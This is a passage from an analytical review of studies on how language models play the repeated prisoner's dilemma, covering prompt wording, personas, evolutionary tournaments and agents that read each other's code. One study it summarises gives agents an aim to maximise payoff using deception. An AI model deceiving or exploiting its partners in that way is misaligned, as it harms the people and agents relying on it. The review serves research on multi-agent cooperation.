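The indirect effect can be much larger, because the opponent reacts to the recorded move. Suppose two tit-for-tat players meet and the program cannot read one player's answer in round 3, so it records a defection. The opponent defects in response in round 4, the first player does the same in round 5, and the two continue to alternate. After ten rounds, one formatting error has given the first player four recorded defections and a cooperation rate of 60%, although it never deliberately defected first.

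The audit doesn't report how many answers were unreadable. GPT-5.2 cooperated 97% of the time with the table persona, so at most 3% of its answers there could have been unreadable. The share could have been much larger with the bullet list in games between copies, where 77% of recorded moves were defections. GPT-5.2 probably rarely fails to follow such a simple format, but a count would show whether that was true here.

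Discarding the affected games instead also introduces bias. Phelps and Russell are missing data from some games because the model refused to play. If a model refuses more often in a ruthless role than in a kind one, the remaining games represent the ruthless role less well.

### Nine added sentences

Pal and colleagues repeated their five questions, each time adding one of nine sentences to the prompt. Four of the sentences encouraged competition, four encouraged concern for the other player, and one was neutral.

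The table gives the share of all 250 answers in which each model cooperated. This share can serve as a rough guide to strategy, but it is not the rate that a real game would produce, because each question counts equally. Always defect scores 0%, grim trigger 40%, win-stay lose-shift 60%, Forgiver 80% and always cooperate 100%.

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
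|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 45% | 40% | 71% | 76% |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible." | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 4% |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 40% |
| "Think about winning." | 0% | 4% | 0% | 50% | 40% |
| "Maximize your own number of points." | 0% | 5% | 6% | 62% | 40% |
| "Play like a pro." | 62% | 47% | 42% | 67% | 40% |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare." | 80% | 96% | 90% | 80% | 76% |
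| "Think about fair outcomes." | 80% | 99% | 81% | 80% | 80% |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit." | 100% | 81% | 100% | 92% | 82% |
| "Be a saint." | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

With no added sentence, the models differ by up to 40 points. Adding a single sentence could move Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and GPT-5 across almost the whole scale, and Llama across 77 points. When told to exploit, all five defected in nearly every answer, and only GPT-5 and Llama sometimes opened with cooperation. When told "Be a saint", four of them cooperated unconditionally, while Llama played Forgiver and still defected in all 50 answers after being exploited.

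Much of this is the models following instructions. If a model exploits its partner when told to, its change of strategy does not mean the measurement is flawed. The effect of adding "Maximize your own number of points" is harder to explain this way, because the prompt already defined the final reward as the total number of points. With that sentence, Claude went from the most cooperative of the five models to the least, while GPT-5 and Llama still opened with cooperation and returned it.

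Constant defection is also a questionable way to maximise points over several rounds, because it gives up the gains from mutual cooperation. The sentence seems to have made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o treat the repeated game much like a single-round game.

Fontana and colleagues included a goal of this kind in the prompt, while Akata and colleagues included none. If such studies disagree about whether Claude or a GPT model is more cooperative, that one line of the prompt could be the reason.

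The effect of an instruction can also depend on the size of the payoffs. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports tests of cooperative and selfish personas on five models, with all payoffs multiplied by the same factor, which leaves the strategic problem unchanged. At the two smallest scales, where every payoff was below one, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish. At larger scales the effect reversed for Gemini and Claude and disappeared for GPT. The paper does not identify the cause, so for now a persona's name does not reliably predict how a model will behave at a new scale.

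### Recognising the textbook game

A model can repeat a strategy from its training text only if it recognises the game in some form. Pal and colleagues used neutral labels instead of the usual vocabulary, but a model could still recognise the game from its four payoffs, which are the standard ones used in Axelrod's tournaments. The models answered with a single letter, so their answers could not show whether they had recognised the game.

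Some of their other experiments give indirect evidence on this question. Claude also played Forgiver with most of the unfamiliar payoffs, so its choice did not depend on seeing the four familiar numbers. However, the ranking of the payoffs still identifies the game. The researchers also point out that comparatively little has been written about strategies with two rounds of memory, yet three of the five models found partner strategies of this kind. This is weak evidence of original reasoning, because a familiar rule such as grim trigger works unchanged with a longer memory.

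Game-theory vocabulary seems to affect what models produce. Pal and colleagues' review of earlier work describes a result from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, in which models wrote strategies for others to play. When the prompts used game-theoretic language, GPT-4o wrote more effective aggressive strategies than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The technical terms may have helped GPT-4o draw on its training data, though the comparison between two models does not establish that.

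A story can hide the game's vocabulary, but it also brings in expectations about the players. Phelps and Russell's prompts described the players as investment partners, and people have views about how partners should behave. Pal and colleagues describe experiments by Backmann and colleagues that placed the dilemma in moral settings. None of the models, which included GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5, consistently chose the moral action. This result does not show whether the models failed to recognise the game or were responding to the setting.

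The moral description in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* has the same difficulty, and it barely hid the game, since the models still had to answer "Cooperate" or "Defect". A better test would use several stories with the same payoffs and a similar moral tone. After each game, researchers would ask the model whether it recognised the problem, then compare its play in the stories it recognised with its play in the others.

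### What a study needs to report

The audit proposes that researchers state their claim first, decide in advance how much variation it can tolerate, and then change details that should not matter. By that standard, it classes the claim that GPT-5.2 cooperates stably with a copy as "implementation-sensitive". Few studies can afford to vary everything, but any study can publish the details that another researcher would need for a fair comparison:

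- The payoffs, with their scale and units.
- The horizon, meaning the number of rounds or the stopping probability, and whether the prompt stated it.
- The history shown, including its length and layout. Phelps and Russell's prompts, for instance, reported only the previous round.
- The goal, word for word, along with any persona.
- The opponent's rule, what the prompt said about the opponent, and separate results for each opponent.
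- The number of games and the number of different wordings. Thirty games with one prompt measure the randomness in a model's answers and give no information about its sensitivity to wording.
- The number of invalid answers in each condition, and the move that replaced them.

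## Tournaments and evolving populations of mixed agents

How well a model does in a group of agents depends on the other agents' strategies. A player that never forgives can do well among defectors but badly among partners who sometimes make mistakes. To study this, researchers run evolutionary tournaments, in which every agent plays every other and the higher scorers get more copies in the next set of matches. The copying represents whatever makes successful agents more common in practice, such as users switching to the product that gets them better results.

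### From pairs to a population

Take the ten-round game with the standard payoffs. Suppose that a share x of the agents always defect and the rest play grim trigger. Two grim-trigger players earn 30 points each, and two constant defectors earn 10 each. When the two types meet, the grim-trigger player earns 9 and the defector 14. If every agent is equally likely to meet every other, the average scores are:

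- Grim trigger: 30(1 − x) + 9x = 30 − 21x
- Always defect: 14(1 − x) + 10x = 14 − 4x

The two scores are equal when x is 16/17, or about 94%. Below that share, grim trigger earns more and spreads, and above it the defectors take over. The starting mix therefore determines whether the population ends up cooperating or defecting.

If the other agents always cooperate instead, they earn 30 − 30x and the defectors earn 50 − 40x. The defectors lead by at least 10 points whatever their share of the population, so selection removes the cooperators and the average score falls from 30 to 10.

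Unconditional cooperators can also make a population of grim-trigger players easier to invade. With no defectors around, the two types earn the same, so chance alone can make unconditional cooperators common. A single defector then earns 50 points from each unconditional cooperator and 14 from each grim-trigger player. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than four ninths of the population, the defector averages more than the 30 points that everyone else earns. A model that never retaliates therefore also harms other agents, because it raises the payoff of agents that defect against everyone.

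### The cost of an accident

Real agents can defect by mistake, for example when a model misreads the log or a program records an unreadable answer as a defection. If one of two grim-trigger players defects by accident in round 3, its partner defects from round 4 onwards, and the first player does the same from round 5. Each finishes with 17 points instead of 30.

The table shows what happens after that accident when both players use the same rule. The last column gives the average in a very long game where each move has a 10% chance of being reversed.

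| Both players use | Points for the player who slipped | Points for its partner | Points per round with 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 32 | 27 | 2.89 |
| Forgiver | 26 | 26 | 2.65 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 30 | 25 | 2.60 |
| Tit-for-tat | 26 | 26 | 2.25 |
| Grim trigger | 17 | 17 | 1.29 |

Two win-stay, lose-shift players quickly return to cooperation after an accidental defection. Both defect in round 4, count that as a loss, and cooperate from round 5. Two Forgivers, like two tit-for-tat players, take turns defecting until another accident interrupts the pattern.

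With 10% noise, the first accident between two grim-trigger players comes after about five rounds on average. From then on they earn 1.29 points a round, the same as two constant defectors, so grim trigger loses the advantage that kept defectors out in the first example.

### Language models among classical strategies

Payne and Alloui-Cros put language models into populations of this kind. Six of their seven tournaments began with 24 agents, two copies each of ten classical strategies, a Gemini model and an OpenAI model. Each tournament had five phases, and in each phase every agent played every other, for 276 matches. After each round a match ended with the stated probability, and no match lasted more than 30 rounds. The older models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer ones were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All four are small models that their developers have since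 superseded.

The ten classical strategies did not include always defect or always cooperate. The most hostile entrants, such as suspicious tit-for-tat and the prober, were milder than always defect, so the results provide little evidence about how the models would perform among committed defectors.

The table gives the number of copies in the last phase, starting from two, and each model's cooperation rate over the whole tournament.

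| Models and stopping probability | Gemini copies | OpenAI copies | Gemini cooperation | OpenAI cooperation | Most common at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, 10% | 2 | 2 | 63.1% | 80.9% | Win-stay, lose-shift (6) |
| Older, 25% | 2 | 2 | 47.3% | 80.2% | Tit-for-tat (3) |
| Newer, 10% | 2 | 3 | 85.2% | 87.6% | Bayesian player (7) |
| Newer, 25% | 2 | 2 | 76.8% | 87.1% | No change |
| Newer, 75% | 16 | 0 | 2.2% | 95.7% | Gemini (16) |
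| Newer, 10%, random player added back each phase | 3 | 2 | 84.4% | 87.3% | Bayesian player and generous tit-for-tat (4 each) |

The paper's text contradicts its tables in two places. The text gives Gemini four copies in the last of these runs, and describes the older OpenAI model as declining at 25%. The counts in the tables add up to 24 in both cases, so the tables are more likely to be right.

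The two models differed sharply only in the run with a 75% stopping probability. Defection is the right opening there, and Gemini almost always defected, while the OpenAI model almost always cooperated and had died out by the third phase. The last phase contained 16 copies of Gemini and eight of suspicious tit-for-tat. Both open with defection, so each player scored 1 point in nearly every round, about a third of what mutual cooperation would have earned.

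### How the selection rule shapes the result

Payne and Alloui-Cros's rule for the next phase starts from each strategy's average score per move, F. It divides F by the average of all the strategies' scores, squares the result and multiplies it by the strategy's current number of copies:

next number of copies = current number × (F / average F)²

The program rounds each result to a whole number. If this leaves too many agents, it removes them one at a time from the lowest-scoring strategy that still has any. If there are too few, it copies the highest scorer.

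A strategy with only two copies has to score about 12% above the average to reach 2.5 and be rounded up to three, and about 13% below it to lose one. A strategy that scored 10% above the average in every phase would therefore never gain a copy. Rounding is a simpler explanation for why nothing changed in the run with a 25% stopping probability, which Payne and Alloui-Cros call an "equilibrium sweet spot". Matches in that run lasted only about four rounds, which probably left the scores too close together for any strategy to cross the threshold.

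The rule can also magnify small differences, as it may have done in the seventh tournament. That tournament had a 10% stopping probability and started with four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian player and the random player. Gemini and the Bayesian player finished with six copies each, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three. Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute Claude's lead over GPT-4o mini to its willingness to restore cooperation.

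OpenAI's whole decline came in one step, from five copies to three, as the random player died out. The random player's low score had pulled down the average, so the other four strategies could all have scored above it. If each had gained a copy, there would have been 23 agents, and the program would have taken all three surplus agents from the lowest scorer. That gives exactly the published numbers if OpenAI scored lowest of the four, perhaps by a tiny margin. After the first phase, OpenAI had gained a copy and Claude had not. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, so the order of these two models could easily be chance.

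### Forgiveness without memory of other matches

The rates at which the newer models returned to cooperation are better evidence of a difference in style because they are based on thousands of moves. The table shows how often each model cooperated after three different outcomes of the previous round.

| Model and tournament | After the partner exploited it | After it exploited the partner | After both defected |
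|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, 10% | 3.4% | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| Gemini, 25% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 12.2% |
| OpenAI, 10% | 15.5% | 33.3% | 8.9% |
| OpenAI, 25% | 18.5% | 55.9% | 16.0% |
| Gemini, with three model types | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |
| OpenAI, with three model types | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude, with three model types | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |

Claude was the most forgiving by all these measures, and Gemini forgave exploitation least in every tournament. Changes between tournaments are harder to interpret. When the researchers kept adding a random player, Gemini's cooperation after being exploited rose from 3.4% to 11.0%, and OpenAI's rose from 15.5% to 23.4%. Payne and Alloui-Cros write that Gemini learned to forgive random defections.

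The model could not have learned this from the tournament, because every match began with an empty history and it was given no information about its other matches or the population. The prompt gave the same rules and stopping probability as in the ordinary 10% run. The change must therefore come from a different mix of opponents and histories, or from chance.

The same objection applies to Gemini's 92.5% cooperation rate in the tournament with three model types. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that Gemini cooperated more because it realised that its opponents were not simple automatons. But after mutual cooperation, Gemini cooperated again 99.2% of the time in both this tournament and the ordinary 10% run. A player that reciprocates has less to punish when its partners defect less, so it cooperates more even if its strategy stays the same.

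### Programs written with an aim

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write whole strategies before the match, each with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral aim. GPT-4o then turned all the strategies into Python programs, 25 for each combination of model, aim and prompt. One of the three prompts described the game directly, another added a step in which the model criticised and rewrote its strategy, and the third disguised the game as a story, such as a trade negotiation.

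The programs then competed in a Moran process, a standard model of selection in a small population. Twelve agents played matches of 1,000 rounds, and in each match an agent used a random program from those written with its aim. The computer picked an agent to copy, with probability proportional to its total score, and the copy replaced an agent picked at random. This repeated until all twelve agents had the same aim. If the aims made no difference, each would take over the population with a probability equal to its starting share.

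The first two columns of the table give the percentage of 100 runs that the aggressive, cooperative and neutral aims won, in that order, when each started with four agents. The other two columns give the aggressive aim's wins when it started with eight of the twelve agents. Under noise, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

| Model and prompt | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
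|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 14 / 53 / 33 | 16 / 42 / 42 | 66 | 59 |
| GPT-4o, self-criticism | 19 / 48 / 33 | 28 / 38 / 34 | 49 | 63 |
| GPT-4o, story | 13 / 38 / 49 | 23 / 41 / 36 | 35 | 60 |
| Claude, direct | 4 / 49 / 47 | 15 / 37 / 48 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude, self-criticism | 16 / 51 / 33 | 37 / 34 / 29 | 50 | 60 |
| Claude, story | 14 / 42 / 44 | 17 / 33 / 50 | 41 | 61 |

Without noise and from an equal start, programs with the aggressive aim always won much less than a third of the runs. The split of the other wins between cooperative and neutral programs means little, because the two kinds played almost identically, usually cooperating first and then playing something like tit-for-tat.

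The aggressive programs lost for the same reason that defectors lose to grim trigger. With the direct prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive programs earned 2.09 points a round against its cooperative ones, which earned 1.55 in those matches. But the cooperative programs earned 3.00 against each other, while the aggressive ones earned 1.81 against each other. In a population that starts with eight aggressive agents, these figures give agents with each of the three aims an average of 1.94 points a round. Selection then favors none of the aims, and the aggressive aim won 66% of the runs, almost exactly its starting share of the population.

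The researchers assigned the aims, so the results do not show how aggressive a model would be without an assigned aim. One of the original stories was about scientists hiding findings from a colleague. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it, so the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

### Why noise helped the aggressive programs

In every population that started with equal shares of each aim, noise raised the aggressive aim's share of wins. The increase was largest for Claude with self-criticism, from 16% to 37%. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise makes aggression harder to detect. When nobody makes mistakes, a defection after a long run of cooperation must be deliberate, but under noise it could be an accident, so an aggressive program can sometimes defect without being punished.

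The payoffs suggest a simpler explanation, which is that noise left little difference between the programs' scores. Under noise, the aggressive programs never scored higher than the cooperative ones against the same type of opponent, but cooperation earned fewer points than it did without noise. Under the direct prompt, Claude's cooperative programs earned 2.99 points a round from each other without noise and 2.07 with it. With self-criticism, every pairing under noise averaged between 1.95 and 2.24 points. When scores are this close, copying becomes nearly random and each aim wins roughly in proportion to its starting share, as happened here.

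The researchers infer from Claude's drop to about 2 points that roughly half of all rounds ended in mutual defection. That estimate is at the top of the possible range, because rounds in which only one player defects average 2.5 points, so an overall average of 2.07 is consistent with mutual defection in 29% to 47% of rounds. Two tit-for-tat players under the same noise would average 2.25 and spend only a quarter of rounds in mutual defection. GPT-4o's cooperative programs averaged 2.62, close to win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver, so they must have had some way of recovering from accidents.

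### The same experiment on newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar repeated this experiment with four American models in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, then with four Chinese models in *Not a Monolith* (2026). Both studies used 500 runs per condition, which makes the percentages more reliable. With the direct prompt, an equal start and no noise, the aggressive aim won 2% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the Chinese models, its share of wins ranged from 1% for Qwen3-Max to 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

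Noise again helped. With the direct prompt, agents with the aggressive aim won 14% to 31% of runs from an equal start across the four American models. When they started as the majority, they won 52% to 63%.

The aggressive programs that did worst were those that defected most. Qwen3-Max's never cooperated, and GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperated in at most 2.5% of rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperated in 41% of rounds with each other and 63% with cooperative programs, and they won far more often. A win for aggressive programs is therefore not always bad for the population. After self-criticism, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive programs won 23% of runs and earned 2.43 points a round from each other, compared with 1.00 under the direct prompt.

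*Not a Monolith* used one model, GPT-5.4 Mini, to translate all the strategies into code. Zúñiga Bolívar presents this as a correction to the original study, in which he believes each developer's model translated its own strategies. That was true of his own earlier study, but Willis and colleagues had already used a single translator. One result changed when he checked it with a different translator. The cooperative aim won most often in nine of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, up from six, so small gaps between the cooperative and neutral aims are not worth interpreting.

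Results can differ between populations. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* cites a later study by Willis's group in which hundreds of agents copy one another's successful behaviour. In that study, newer models made the outcome worse for the agents as a whole, which could be due to the number of agents or the way they copy. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), an experiment in which groups of six agents face a shared risk, compares populations of 6 and 30. Population size affects both which agents meet and how selection proceeds, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

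The Moran process also has no mutation, so an aim that dies out can never return. Suzuki and Arita, whose study Pal and colleagues summarise, included mutation. They gave each Llama 2 agent a personality description of about ten words and estimated how it would play. When agents reproduced, a language model rewrote some of the descriptions to sound more or less cooperative. The populations often became stuck in defection, but cooperation repeatedly re-emerged.

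### Forgiver in a field without defectors

Pal and colleagues ran tournaments without reproduction, using the memory-1 strategies they had inferred for their five models. They ran one for each of 15 versions of the questions: the baseline, the version with "Play like a pro" added, four stopping probabilities and nine sets of payoffs. Claude's strategy was Forgiver in all but one of these versions. It always finished in the top three, and it won 12 of the 15 tournaments when each strategy also played a copy of itself and 11 when it did not.

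This success depended on the other entrants. In the baseline version, the four strategies other than Gemini's open with cooperation and keep cooperating with one another, so each earns 3 points a round in those matches. Their scores can differ only in matches against Gemini's strategy, which sometimes opens with a defection. At a stopping probability of 1%, Claude's and GPT-5's strategies each earn about 2.98 points a round against Gemini's, while GPT-4o's grim trigger earns 2.85 because it never returns to cooperation after an opening defection.

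Adding one constant defector to the five players would put GPT-4o's strategy ahead of Claude's and make it the winner of the baseline tournament. Against the defector, Claude's strategy earns half a point a round and GPT-4o's earns almost a full point, which more than cancels the difference of 0.13. Forgiver works well among players that try to cooperate but sometimes start badly, but the tournaments did not test it among players that never cooperate.

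### Programs that read each other's code

In all these tournaments, an agent could judge its partner only by its partner's moves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, let agents read the program they were playing against. This can make cooperation safe even in a single round. If both agents submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against any other program, they will cooperate, and neither can do better by changing only its own program. Game theorists call any pair of programs with this property a program equilibrium.

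To play this way, a model has to understand strategic code. The researchers gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies from the Axelrod library and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names removed, and 84% with every other name in the code scrambled as well. But always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all keep cooperating with an unconditional cooperator, so the test does not measure whether a model can tell from the code which partners would retaliate.

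In the main experiment, copies of the open model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They did this ten times, seeing their opponent's previous program and the results before writing each new one. Each agent had one of three aims: to maximise its payoff, to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to maximise it using deception where that helped.

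The deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents, though they and the pure maximisers took some advantage of the cooperative agents. All three types did best when paired with a cooperative agent. The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first of the ten games and relied more on the record of moves afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs also became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat.

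Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to calculate how a large population would change. In their model, a type's growth rate equals its average score minus the population's average, with no rounding or randomness. Both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable, much as populations of grim trigger or constant defection can be in the ten-round example. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over from every starting mix. Cooperative aims may have done better in the prisoner's dilemma because tit-for-tat is easy to write as a program.

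Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that real agents may not have full access to a partner's code. A deployed language model's behaviour also depends on billions of numerical parameters, which another agent cannot read the way it can read a short Python program.

### Deployed agents

Most of these tournaments make every agent play every other and give it no information about opponents it hasn't met. Deployed agents may be able to send messages, choose their partners and check potential partners' records, and each of these affects whether cooperating is worthwhile.

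Defectors can benefit from being free to leave their partners. In the ten-round example, a constant defector earns 14 points from a grim-trigger partner, because the partner stops cooperating after the first round. If the defector could move to a new grim-trigger partner after every round, it would earn 5 points each time, or 50 in all. If partners could see its record and refuse to play, it might earn nothing. A tournament with fixed pairs and no reputations does not model either situation.

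Reputation may also change which models do well. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could decide whether to help others based on how those others had treated third parties. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, whereas Gemini finished ahead of Claude in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament. The two experiments used different models and different games, so reputation is only one possible reason for the different rankings.

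Selection outside the laboratory also differs from copying the agent that scored best in the last set of matches. A company may choose a model for its price or its coding ability, and an update from the developer can change thousands of agents at once.

No published study appears to have observed deployed agents in a repeated dilemma with known payoffs. The closest evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers about 185,000 active agents of the more than 1.5 million registered there. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that only 4.1% of interactions were reciprocated and that conversations stopped at four replies. Many agents therefore had little of the repeated contact that tit-for-tat depends on.

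*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that they objected when others broke a community's norms but tended to withdraw from personal conflicts instead of escalating them. The tournaments do not allow withdrawal, since players can only cooperate or defect. A study by Yee and Sharma, cited in *Governance by Design* (2026), reported a 6.7% success rate for cooperative tasks on the site, but a task could fail from a lack of ability as easily as from a lack of cooperation.

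Moltbook is also weak evidence about what agents do on their own, because people run the agents and can tell them what to post. Researchers still disagree about how much of the activity is human. The posts have no fixed payoffs, so an observer cannot tell whether an agent that ignores another has defected, followed its instructions or had nothing to gain.
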